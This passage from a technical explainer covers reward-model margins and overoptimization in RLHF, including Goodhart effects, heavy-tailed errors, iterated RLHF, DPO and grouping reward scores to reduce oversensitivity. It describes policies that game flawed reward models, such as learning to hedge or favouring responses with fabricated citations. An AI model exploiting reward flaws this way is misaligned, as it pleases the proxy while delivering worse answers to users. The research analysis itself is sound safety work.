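Neither result means that wide margins protect a policy. Best-of-n ignores the scale of the scores, so scale can't explain a link between loss and gold reward there. The link must come from better rankings, or from gaps that are wide in the right places. Gao and colleagues also note that rescaling the scores would probably not have changed their PPO runs, because those runs used Adam. Almost all of the runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show what a uniform shrink in margins would do when a penalty is present.

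### How much gain the comparisons can support

The 2022 formulas describe how gold reward varies with optimization but leave out the number of training comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain from optimization can be at most

σ × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

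where *K* is the KL budget, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate limits. A policy that moves by a KL divergence of *K* can't raise the mean of a normal distribution by more than σ√(2*K*), however good its information. And *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The best of that many normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log(2*pM*)) above the mean. Raising *K* above about log(2*pM*) therefore gains nothing, so the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, it should rise by about 2.3 units. With *p* at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

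To test this, the researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation across training sets, compared with 99.0% for log *M* and 80.3% for √*M*. With noisy labels, 33.6% of which contradicted the gold reward, the fits were looser, at about 95% to 96%, and log *M* fitted slightly better than √(log *M*) for the smallest proxy. The results are strong evidence of very slow growth, but not of its exact form.

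These experiments reweighted or selected responses rather than training a policy. They also located each peak from the gold scores, which a developer can't see. The law describes how high the peak is, but not how steeply the gold reward falls beyond it.

The paper's proof uses a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A response that no comparison covers therefore gets the average score, and two such responses have a gap of zero. With this proxy, any policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward, so overoptimization can't occur. The small gaps between unfamiliar responses protect the policy. Trained reward models don't reliably keep these gaps small. LeVine and colleagues found that gaps stayed wide on lightly altered text after accuracy had begun to fall.

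### Signal, noise and the margin

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Its mildest form, regressional Goodhart, needs only a proxy with random error. Write the proxy score of a response as *S* = *X* + *Z*, where *X* is the gold reward and *Z* is an independent error. Both are normal, and both are measured from their means. The best prediction of *X* from *S* is then a straight line whose slope is the covariance of *X* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. Because *Z* is independent of *X*, the covariance is just Var(*X*), so

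expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

Selecting for a high proxy score favors both higher quality and errors that happen to raise the score, in proportion to their variances. Gao and colleagues prove this identity and show that it also holds approximately when the errors are small and bounded.

The same two variances determine pairwise accuracy. For two randomly drawn responses, the gap in gold reward and the gap in proxy score are jointly normal, with a correlation equal to the square root of the slope. Two such variables have the same sign with probability

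accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√slope) / π.

Suppose the error variance is 0.25 and the gold rewards of the policy's responses have a variance of 1. Later the responses become closer in quality, and the variance of their gold rewards falls to 0.25 while the error variance stays the same. The last column of the table instead shows what happens when every score of the original reward model is halved.

| | Original | Responses closer in quality | All scores halved |
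|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own pairs | 85% | 75% | 85% |
| Gold gain per unit of proxy gain, after rescaling | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Proxy gain from best-of-16 | 1.97 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| Gold gain from best-of-16 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 1.58 |

The average margin halves in both cases, but the gold gain from best-of-16 falls by 60% in one and not at all in the other. Accuracy can distinguish the two cases if it is measured on pairs drawn from the current policy, as the responses being selected are. In this model, steady accuracy on those pairs rules out a loss of signal relative to noise. If there were such a loss, accuracy on the policy's responses would fall to 75% but stay at 85% on an old benchmark, because the benchmark's pairs still differ in quality as much as before.

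These accuracies measure agreement with the gold reward. With labels from people who disagree with each other, both would be closer to 50% and the fall would be harder to detect. The model also assumes that the reward model's errors are independent of quality. This assumption fails if the reward model favours long answers and length is correlated with quality.

With a lower slope, each gain in proxy reward adds less gold reward, but the slope is always positive, so regressional Goodhart can't make gold reward fall under these assumptions. Gao and colleagues did observe declines, so they conclude that the errors must break the assumptions or that another mechanism was at work. They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes responses outside the range where the proxy was accurate. They attribute most of β to it, and link regressional error to the early shortfall between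 proxy and gold gains.

### Rare, large errors

Errors can have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Quality and error contribute to a very high proxy score in fixed proportions when errors are normal, but with sufficiently heavy tails the score is almost all error, because one huge error is more likely than an exceptional response. The expected gold reward then falls back towards the average as the proxy score rises.

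A small change to the example above has a similar effect. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a flaw, perhaps a fabricated citation, that makes the reward model score it 10 points too high, and that flawed responses are otherwise of average quality.

| Responses to choose from | Gold gain without the flaw | Gold gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.22 |

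With 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, in which case best-of-n will pick a flawed response. Yet the flaw lowers accuracy on random pairs by less than 0.1 percentage points and doesn't lower the average margin. A developer watching for narrow margins would miss it, because it produces a few enormous margins instead.

The experiments described here do not establish how heavy the tails of real reward models are. Test sets of ordinary size are poorly suited to measuring this, since 2,000 pairs would contain about four responses with a flaw this rare.

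### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome of optimization. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold reward, using the same settings, and divided the first policy's gain in gold reward by the second's. They optimized with best-of-n, choosing from up to 1,280 responses, and with PPO without a KL penalty.

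Accuracy on RewardBench predicted the outcome moderately well, with a Spearman correlation (which equals 1 when two rankings match) of 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. But policies trained on proxies of similar accuracy could get very different results. With the model trained on unflipped labels as gold, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n sampled more responses. It fell noticeably under nearly every proxy when the gold model was instead trained with 15% of its labels flipped, including under some proxies that were as accurate as ones used with the first gold model.

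Under the formula linking accuracy to slope, all these combinations should fall on one curve, but several lay well off it. Wen and colleagues infer that errors other than regressional ones affected the results. However, their design uses gold rewards learned from corrupted labels, which are a strange standard, so part of the difference may come from the standard rather than the proxies.

Random label errors cap the margins of a well-fitted model, so the ten models probably differed in margin size as well as accuracy. The paper doesn't report their margins, but it includes two tests that depend on them.

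The first used the calibration error, with pairs grouped by margin. It barely correlated with the outcome (0.173 for best-of-n and 0.063 for PPO), whereas plain accuracy on two responses per prompt had correlations of 0.635 and 0.642. This is weaker evidence against margins than it appears, because calibration error is sensitive to the overall scale of the scores, which matters little for best-of-n or for PPO without a KL penalty.

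The second test avoids the problem of scale. Wen and colleagues scored five responses to each prompt with both the proxy and the gold reward, then correlated the two sets of scores. A Pearson correlation reflects the relative sizes of the gaps between responses, while a Spearman correlation uses only the order of the responses.

| Measure of agreement between proxy and gold | Correlation with best-of-n outcome | Correlation with PPO outcome |
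|---|---|---|
| Pearson, order and relative gaps | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Spearman, order only | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Knowing the relative sizes of the gaps as well as the order added almost nothing to predictions of how a policy would turn out. This is the most direct evidence available on the question, but all ten models shared an architecture, a loss and a source of error. The result might not hold for reward models whose margins differ for other reasons, such as poor separation of similar programs.

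Testing a reward model on the policy's own responses does not always predict the results of optimization better. Accuracy on pairs written by the Llama model that Wen and colleagues later optimized correlated at 0.644 with the best-of-n outcome and 0.648 with the PPO outcome, which was worse than RewardBench's own pairs for best-of-n and slightly better for PPO. The quality of the responses mattered more than their origin. The most informative pairs for PPO paired a highly ranked response with a middling one, while those for best-of-n paired a middling response with a poor one. PPO pushes the policy further, so it depends more on whether the proxy can rank good responses. However, the study compared different reward models before any training. Detecting a change during a run means comparing one reward model with itself as the responses change, and fresh pairs are still the right ones for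 that.

### When the policy leaves the training data behind

A reward model learns from responses that an early version of the policy wrote. Ackermann and colleagues show why its errors can grow as the policy changes, even with unlimited labels. No reward model represents human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in its training data. That approximation is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses, just as the straight line that best fits one stretch of a curve is not the best fit for the next.

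Their remedy, which retrains the reward model on the old labels, weights each pair by comparing the current policy's probabilities with the original policy's:

weight = [π_now(preferred) × π_now(rejected)] / [π_start(preferred) × π_start(rejected)].

On average, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on new ones. In practice, such weights vary so much that a few pairs would dominate, so the researchers flattened them severely. With the settings in their main experiments, no pair could get a weight above about 1.002, and a pair that had become a million times less likely kept a weight of about 0.99. The correction can only have worked by slightly discounting pairs that the policy had almost stopped generating.

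The full method still improved win rates on summarization. Over three seeds, a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved from 47.3% to 75.4% in a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the verdicts, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. But much of the gain may come from the method's change to the KL penalty, as it did in the single-run comparison described earlier. The results are therefore stronger evidence for refreshing the reward model and the KL reference together than for the claim that the reweighting itself repaired the reward model.

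Collecting new labels is the more expensive alternative. Gao and colleagues calculated the expected gain, assuming their PPO formula held with the same α and β in every round. Splitting the distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward. The second round would add 0.69β*d*, the third 0.41β*d* and the fourth 0.29β*d*. New rounds would reduce the damage that β measures but not the regressional shortfall in α.

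In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the latest policy generated new pairs for 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, with most of the improvement in the first three, broadly as the formula predicts. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive in that range.

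Training each proxy reward model on the pairs from all rounds worked better than using only the newest pairs or a fixed-size sample of all of them. With smaller models, averaging the proxies from different rounds worked less well than training on all the pairs, though ensembles came close with larger models. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each round was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round carried over its overoptimization, and some never recovered even with a better reward model.

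When margins have shrunk on fresh responses, these results favor adding fresh pairs while keeping the old ones. If the gold reward has also fallen already, they favor going back to an earlier checkpoint as well.

### Margins without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on labelled pairs without first building a reward model. Turning around the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty assigns every policy an implicit reward:

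implicit reward = λ × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability).

The implicit margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and DPO uses this margin in the Bradley-Terry loss. Training logs usually include both the margin and the implicit accuracy, so developers often first encounter shrinking margins when using DPO.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three losses and seven values of λ. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and the formula that Gao and colleagues found for PPO fitted the curve well. Policies with a weak KL constraint typically did best after only a quarter of a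 pass through the data. Ackermann and colleagues later also saw DPO deteriorate with longer training.

The three losses treat the implicit margin *m* differently. DPO's loss, −log σ(*m*), always rewards a wider margin. SLiC's, max(0, 1 − *m*), stops rewarding a wider margin once *m* reaches 1. IPO's, (*m* − 1)², penalizes margins above 1 as well as below it. DPO and SLiC overoptimized to a similar degree and IPO less, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. Since SLiC did no better than DPO, removing the reward for wide margins doesn't seem to be enough. Penalizing them may help, but IPO also moved the policy less at the same λ, which would by itself delay a decline.

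Neither implicit accuracy nor the loss predicted the win rate well. With DPO and SLiC, there was little or no relationship. With IPO, models with higher accuracy also had higher win rates, but only because larger models scored higher on both. Among models of the same size, there was no relationship.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contains one label preferring A to B and another preferring B to A, so the DPO loss is lowest when the margin between them is zero. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time achieves that, but so does one that almost always writes C, which isn't in the dataset, as long as A and B remain equally unlikely. The two policies have the same margins, accuracy and loss, but one of them may be useless. Implicit margins measure how a policy ranks the responses in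 the dataset, and training can move most of the policy's probability to responses outside it.

### Whether margins shrink first

None of these studies shows margins shrinking before the gold reward falls. Several compare finished policies, and those that followed a policy through training recorded quantities other than margins.

In Ackermann and colleagues' two-dimensional problem, the true reward rose and then declined as the reward model lost accuracy on the current policy's samples. This gives some support for monitoring accuracy on fresh pairs, though it comes from a toy problem with a reward model of four hidden units.

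Wolf and colleagues measured something closer to margins. Every 300 training steps, they standardized the proxy and gold scores of the policy's responses to 2,000 prompts and measured how different the two distributions were. In every round, the difference shrank at first and then grew again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. But this measure needs a gold reward, pools responses across prompts, and would grow whether the gaps between scores had become too wide or too narrow. The researchers also didn't test whether the difference began to grow before the gold reward fell.

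There is reason to expect the opposite order when a policy exploits an error in the reward model. Suppose the reward model gives 3 extra points to any response with a certain flaw, the flaw lowers the gold reward by 1 point, and the policy's responses are otherwise equal.

| Share of responses with the flaw | Reward variance | Change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 2.25 | −0.50 |
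| 99% | 0.09 | −0.99 |

As the flaw spreads, the gaps between the policy's responses first widen, because some have the flaw and others don't. They narrow again only when nearly every response has it. A developer who relied on narrowing gaps as a warning would notice the problem only after most of the harm was done, and could not distinguish the policy in the last row from the one in the first by looking at the gaps alone.

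## When smaller margins are an improvement: equally good responses

If a reward model stops giving one of two equally good responses a higher score, its average margin shrinks, but its accuracy on a standard benchmark stays the same. This is an improvement, because a margin between equally good responses is an error that a policy can learn. *Discretizing Reward Models*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, calls this error oversensitivity and finds it in four popular reward models.

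### Correct answers with very different scores

One prompt in the paper asks for the name of a Wimbledon 2019 winner. The table shows how two reward models scored five of the six correct answers and both wrong ones.

| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes, men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes, women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes, women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
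| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes, men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | yes, men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Skywork V1 scores Djokovic 18 points above Farah, although both answers are correct, and scores Farah slightly below Sock, which is wrong. Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes each of the five correct answers once. After normalization, Djokovic's score is 1.1 standard deviations above the group's average and Farah's is 1.4 below it. The update makes Djokovic more likely and Farah less likely, although none of the five answers' probabilities needed to change. Sampling more responses doesn't help, because the reward model scores Djokovic higher every time.

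### Why strict preferences miss the problem

Most benchmarks contain only prompts on which one response is better than the others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this format in five of its six domains. Each prompt has one correct and three incorrect responses, and the reward model gets credit for scoring the correct one highest. These prompts don't include equally good responses, so a model gets no credit for being able to score such responses equally.

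*Discretizing Reward Models* replaces accuracy with two measures. Each response to a prompt has a true quality level, which is a whole number, and score gaps of up to a tolerance ε count as ties. For two responses *a* and *b*,

discriminative ability = P(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) > ε, given that *a* is better),

specificity = P(|*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)| ≤ ε, given that they are equally good).

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. When accuracy includes equal pairs, it is the average of sensitivity and specificity at a tolerance of zero, weighted by the share of each kind of pair. Suppose 40% of pairs are truly equal and a reward model ranks 95% of the others correctly. Continuous scores almost never match exactly, so the model gets nearly every equal pair wrong. Its accuracy is about 0.6 × 95%, or 57%, compared with 95% on a benchmark that leaves out the equal pairs.

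### A perfect ranking with poor specificity

Even a reward model that never misranks a pair can be highly oversensitive. Suppose each quality level adds *s* to the score, and each response has an error drawn uniformly between −*s*/2 and *s*/2. The difference *t* between two errors, measured in units of *s*, has a triangular distribution with density 1 − |*t*| between −1 and 1.

For two responses one level apart, the score gap is 1 + *t*. It is no larger than ε when *t* is below ε − 1, which is a corner of the triangle with base ε and height ε. The area of that corner is ε²/2, so

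discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2.

For two equally good responses, the gap is just *t*. It is larger than ε in either direction in two corners, each with base and height 1 − ε. Their combined area is (1 − ε)², so

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε).

At a tolerance of 0.2, discriminative ability is 98% but specificity is only 36%, meaning the reward model treats 64% of equal pairs as different. Raising the tolerance to two-thirds lowers discriminative ability to 78% and raises specificity to 89%. Their average of 83% is the highest at any tolerance.

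If there are only two quality levels, a threshold halfway between them raises both measures to 100%, because every good response gets a reward of 1 and every bad one gets 0. But a threshold through the middle of one level's scores would give half of the equal pairs at that level rewards that differ by 1.

Normally distributed errors have no such limits, so grouping then loses some correct rankings. If the levels are two standard deviations of error apart, the raw scores rank 92% of unequal pairs correctly and 8% wrongly. The midpoint threshold ranks 71% correctly and 2.5% wrongly, and ties the rest. It also gives the same reward to 73% of equal pairs. The paper proves that grouping still raises the average of discriminative ability and specificity at every tolerance below one level. That average weights the two equally, but a developer whose prompts rarely have several equally good answers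 should give discriminative ability more weight.

### Grouping scores that are too close to tell apart

Real reward models don't come with known quality levels, so the paper estimates groups from the scores in four steps. It uses Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of a network's units and repeats the calculation to see how much the result varies.

1. Score each response four times with 2% dropout, and take the standard deviation of the scores as that response's noise, σ.
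2. For each pair with a score gap *g*, calculate the probability that the underlying scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution and *v* = √(σ₁² + σ₂²), this is Φ((Δ − *g*)/*v*) − Φ((−Δ − *g*)/*v*).
3. Merge responses into groups, starting with the closest, as long as every pair in a group has a probability above a cutoff *p*\*.
4. Rank the groups by average score and use each group's rank as the reward for all its responses.

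For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10 and *p*\* to 0.8. With an assumed noise of 2 points for each of the seven tennis answers, Djokovic and Hsieh, which are 6.9 points apart, have a probability of 86% and can share a group. Djokovic and Cabal are 14.1 points apart, which gives only 7%. The answers therefore form two groups, one with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh, and the other with Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis. This grouping helps by removing the policy's incentive to favor Djokovic over Hsieh, but it also removes the reward difference between Cabal and the two wrong answers.

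Any noise below about 2.6 points would produce the same groups, so Δ matters more here than the dropout estimate. The researchers' own tests are consistent with this. Using 3, 4, 8 or 12 dropout samples made almost no difference, and averaging four dropout scores without grouping them didn't help. (The specificity in the test of sample numbers was about 44%, compared with 52.5% in the main results, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.)

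The researchers chose Δ and *p*\* separately for each reward model, using 13 handwritten prompts. For ArmoRM, they set Δ to 0.08, which is more than the range of its scores for the tennis prompt. Unless the noise is large, all the answers would fall into one group and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt. The method increased GRPO's average running time by 15%.

### Tests on tied answers

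The sixth domain of RewardBench 2, called Ties, is an exception to the benchmark's usual format. It has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two tests:

Ties score = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × margin.

A prompt passes the accuracy test if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. It passes the margin test if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose three correct answers score 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2, and the highest-scoring wrong one scores 3.0. The gap between right and wrong is 1.2 and the spread among correct answers is 0.8, so the prompt passes both tests. If the top answer scored 6.0, the spread would be 1.8 and the prompt would fail only the margin test.

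Neither test depends on the scale of the scores, so shrinking every margin by the same factor doesn't affect either result. But the margin test doesn't detect any spread in the scores of correct answers that is smaller than their gap to the wrong answers, and a policy can still learn from that spread.

Ties counts for a sixth of the overall benchmark score, so a model can have a high average despite a weaker Ties score. Among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, the one with the highest average, 84.1, scored 81.2 on Ties, while another with an average of 80.5 scored 90.6. Training data can also affect the Ties score a great deal. The best reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another, and 87.6 with both.

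*Discretizing Reward Models* applied its own measures to these prompts, treating all correct answers as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad. It set the tolerance at 10% of the spread of scores within a prompt.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw → grouped | Specificity, raw → grouped | Ties score, raw → grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 80.2 → 69.8 |
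| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Without grouping, the models separated right from wrong answers very well but treated more than half of the equal pairs as different. Grouping raised specificity for all four models but lowered discriminative ability, slightly for the Skywork models and greatly for GRM. It also lowered every model's official Ties score, because a prompt fails the accuracy test if even one right answer ties with a wrong one. For GRM, the share of prompts that passed fell from 83.3% to 35.3%. Splitting the scores at their median, a cruder way to form groups, raised specificity to about 60% but cut discriminative ability to about 67%.

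### A reward for hedging

The researchers also built reward models with a known flaw. They sampled responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and sorted them by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". In most training pairs, the two responses matched in style and the correct one was preferred. In the rest, both were equally correct and the hedged one was preferred. These style pairs made up 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for another.

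With 20% style pairs, policies trained on the raw scores first improved at following instructions, then got worse as they hedged increasingly. When asked a riddle whose answer was a casino, one of these policies inserted "possibly" throughout its answer by step 112. The policy trained on grouped rewards answered "I am a Casino" with little hedging, and its answer did not change after step 64. Training on raw scores did less damage with 10% style pairs.

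Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when 10% of the pairs were style pairs but failed badly when 20% were. Grouping was more robust because a preference for hedging produces small gaps between equally correct answers, and grouping removes small gaps. It would not remove a style preference as strong as the preference for correctness.

Developers can also remove a known bias directly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that linear probes, which read a feature from a reward model's internal activations, can reduce biases related to length, uncertainty and position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. Sycophancy and sensitivity to a particular model's style were hard to correct this way. Probes leave the other reward gaps in place, so they are the more conservative choice when a developer knows which feature makes the reward model score equally good answers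 differently.

### Training policies on grouped rewards

In the most realistic test, *Discretizing Reward Models* trained the same Llama model with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half from instruction-following and mathematics datasets and half from real conversations. Only the reward models scored the responses. The researchers compared raw and grouped scores from four reward models, at two strengths of the KL penalty and with three seeds each. They then tested the policies on IFEval, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems).

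Grouping did better in 10 of the 24 comparisons and worse in none, counting a difference only when the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages didn't overlap. Three of the 10 improvements were on MATH, where the starting model scored 47.2%.

| Reward model | Weak penalty (λ = 0.01), raw → grouped | Strong penalty (λ = 0.05), raw → grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
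| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

The gains were largest with the weaker reward models, and much of the benefit came from training harming the policies less. Policies trained on ArmoRM's grouped scores still ended below the starting model. With Skywork V1, the gains were under two points.

The claim that grouping never did significantly worse needs qualifying. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, the average on MATH fell by 18 points, but the standard deviation was 28.3 points, so the drop did not count as significant. One of the three runs had failed by answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question. The researchers note that policies trained on raw scores also failed this way. Three seeds are too few to tell how often either method causes this failure.

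### Useful variance and harmful variance

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Razin and colleagues that higher reward variance speeds up learning. The paper's answer is that variance helps when it comes from differences in quality and harms when it comes from differences between equals. The two parts add up exactly. If a policy writes a good response with probability *p* and a bad one otherwise, the uniform-error model above gives

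reward variance = *p*(1 − *p*)*s*² + *s*²/12,

where the first term comes from quality and the second from gaps between equals.

| Share of good responses | Variance from quality | Variance between equals | Share of variance between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 *s*² | 0.083 *s*² | 25% |
| 95% | 0.048 *s*² | 0.083 *s*² | 64% |
| 99% | 0.010 *s*² | 0.083 *s*² | 89% |

As the policy improves, more of the reward variance comes from arbitrary preferences between good answers. Removing that variance makes margins smaller without weakening the useful signal. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' finding, because their slow reward model also compressed the gaps between good and bad answers.

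Neither paper measured the two kinds of variance separately and compared their effects on a policy. The realistic training test compared grouping only with raw scores, so some of the improvement could have come from limiting extreme scores rather than from giving equally good responses the same score.

### Separating the two with labelled ties

To find out which gaps narrowed, a developer whose margins have shrunk can score a small set of tied pairs and a set of pairs with a clear winner. The invented figures below are for three retrained reward models with the same accuracy on the clear pairs and the same average gap over an equal mix of both sets.

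| | Old model | Smaller scale | Better specificity | Lost signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, clear pairs | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average gap, tied pairs | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average gap, both sets | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Clear gap ÷ tied gap | 2.0 | 2.0 | 14 | 0.67 |

The ratio in the last row doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If it holds steady, only the scale has changed, and if it rises, the reward model has become better at giving equally good responses similar scores. Both sets are necessary because a model that gives every response the same score has perfect specificity.

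Ties are easiest to get from prompts with a fixed list of correct answers. They can also come from careful paraphrases, like those in *reWordBench*. The set should also include responses from the current policy that several people have judged equally good. With 200 tied pairs, each from a different prompt, the 95% interval for specificity is at most about 7 percentage points either way. That is narrow enough to detect a change as large as GRM's but not one as small as Skywork V2's.

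Labellers can split evenly on a pair even when none of them considers the responses equally good. Zhang and colleagues sort disagreements into underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors, and only some of these involve responses that anyone considers equal. Labellers should therefore be able to choose "equally good", and the set should keep only pairs for which most of them do.

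### What grouping can lose

Grouping discards real differences smaller than a group, such as partial progress on a hard problem. *ReDit* (2025) instead adds random noise to discrete rewards, and reports that on GSM8K this sped up early learning and prevented the vanishing and exploding gradients that occurred without it. Both versions reached high rewards after 1,000 steps, but the one with noise did better on the test set. Unlike oversensitivity, fresh random noise doesn't consistently favor any response, so a policy can't learn to exploit it.

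Whole-number scores don't make a reward specific either, since two equally good answers can get a 7 and an 8 as easily as a 7.1 and a 7.9. According to *ODRPO*, which studies training on ratings from language-model judges, scores from 1 to 10 still vary with the judge's prompt and with random sampling, and a single noisy rating can distort the normalization for a whole group.

Grouping also makes training sensitive to the reward scale again, even under GRPO, because Δ is in raw score units. If every Skywork V1 score in the tennis example shrank to 40% of its size, the range would fall from 20.6 points to 8.2. With Δ still at 10, all seven answers would fall into one group, so an otherwise harmless change of scale would remove the entire signal from that prompt. A developer who retrains the reward model therefore has to choose Δ again before using grouped rewards.

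## Training losses that set the margin

Grouping acts on scores a reward model has already produced, but a developer can also shape margins earlier, through the loss that trains the model. The standard Bradley-Terry loss treats slight and strong preferences alike. Some alternatives widen margins where the preference is strong, and others keep all scores small. Most of the evidence for these alternatives concerns the reward model's accuracy, and a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy.

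### The margin term and the scaled loss

Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2, its open language model of 2023, on graded preferences. It subtracted an amount *m* from each margin before computing the loss, with a larger *m* for a stronger preference:

margin loss = −log σ(margin − *m*).

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives one set of values that Meta tried for *m*: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Subtracting *m* shifts the loss curve to the right, so a pair with *m* = 3 gets the same push at a margin of 3 as an ordinary pair gets at a margin of 0. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta found the term could raise the accuracy of its helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs that were easy to separate,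 but this finding concerns only the reward model.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved *m* outside the logarithm:

scaled loss = −*m* × log σ(margin), with *m* = 1, 2 or 3.

This has much the same effect as showing the model a strong preference three times and a slight one once. The table gives a few worked cases, with the slope (the pressure towards a wider margin) in brackets.

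| Model's margin | Labelled strength *m* | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.13 (0.12) | 0.05 (0.05) |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 (0.73) | 2.13 (0.88) | 1.31 (0.73) |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

When the model already separates a strongly preferred pair by 3 points, the margin loss pushes about ten times as hard as the ordinary loss, and the scaled loss three times as hard. When the model has a strong preference badly wrong, the scaled loss pushes harder than the margin loss, whose slope can't exceed 1. Wang and colleagues worry that a high loss on correctly ranked pairs could drive the model away from predictions it already has right. This seems unlikely for the pair itself, since the loss always pushes towards a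 wider margin. The more likely problem is that training uses its updates on pairs that need no correction.

For the comparison, three to five people judged most pairs on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. The researchers dropped pairs on which the judgements conflicted or averaged about zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 91.5% with both the ordinary loss and the margin loss, and 92.7% with the scaled loss. Compared with the ordinary loss, the margin loss raised accuracy on safety pairs from 90.5% to 94.6% but lowered it on reasoning pairs from 97.9% to 94.8%. The scaled loss's lead is modest, and the researchers picked each model's best checkpoint by its RewardBench score.

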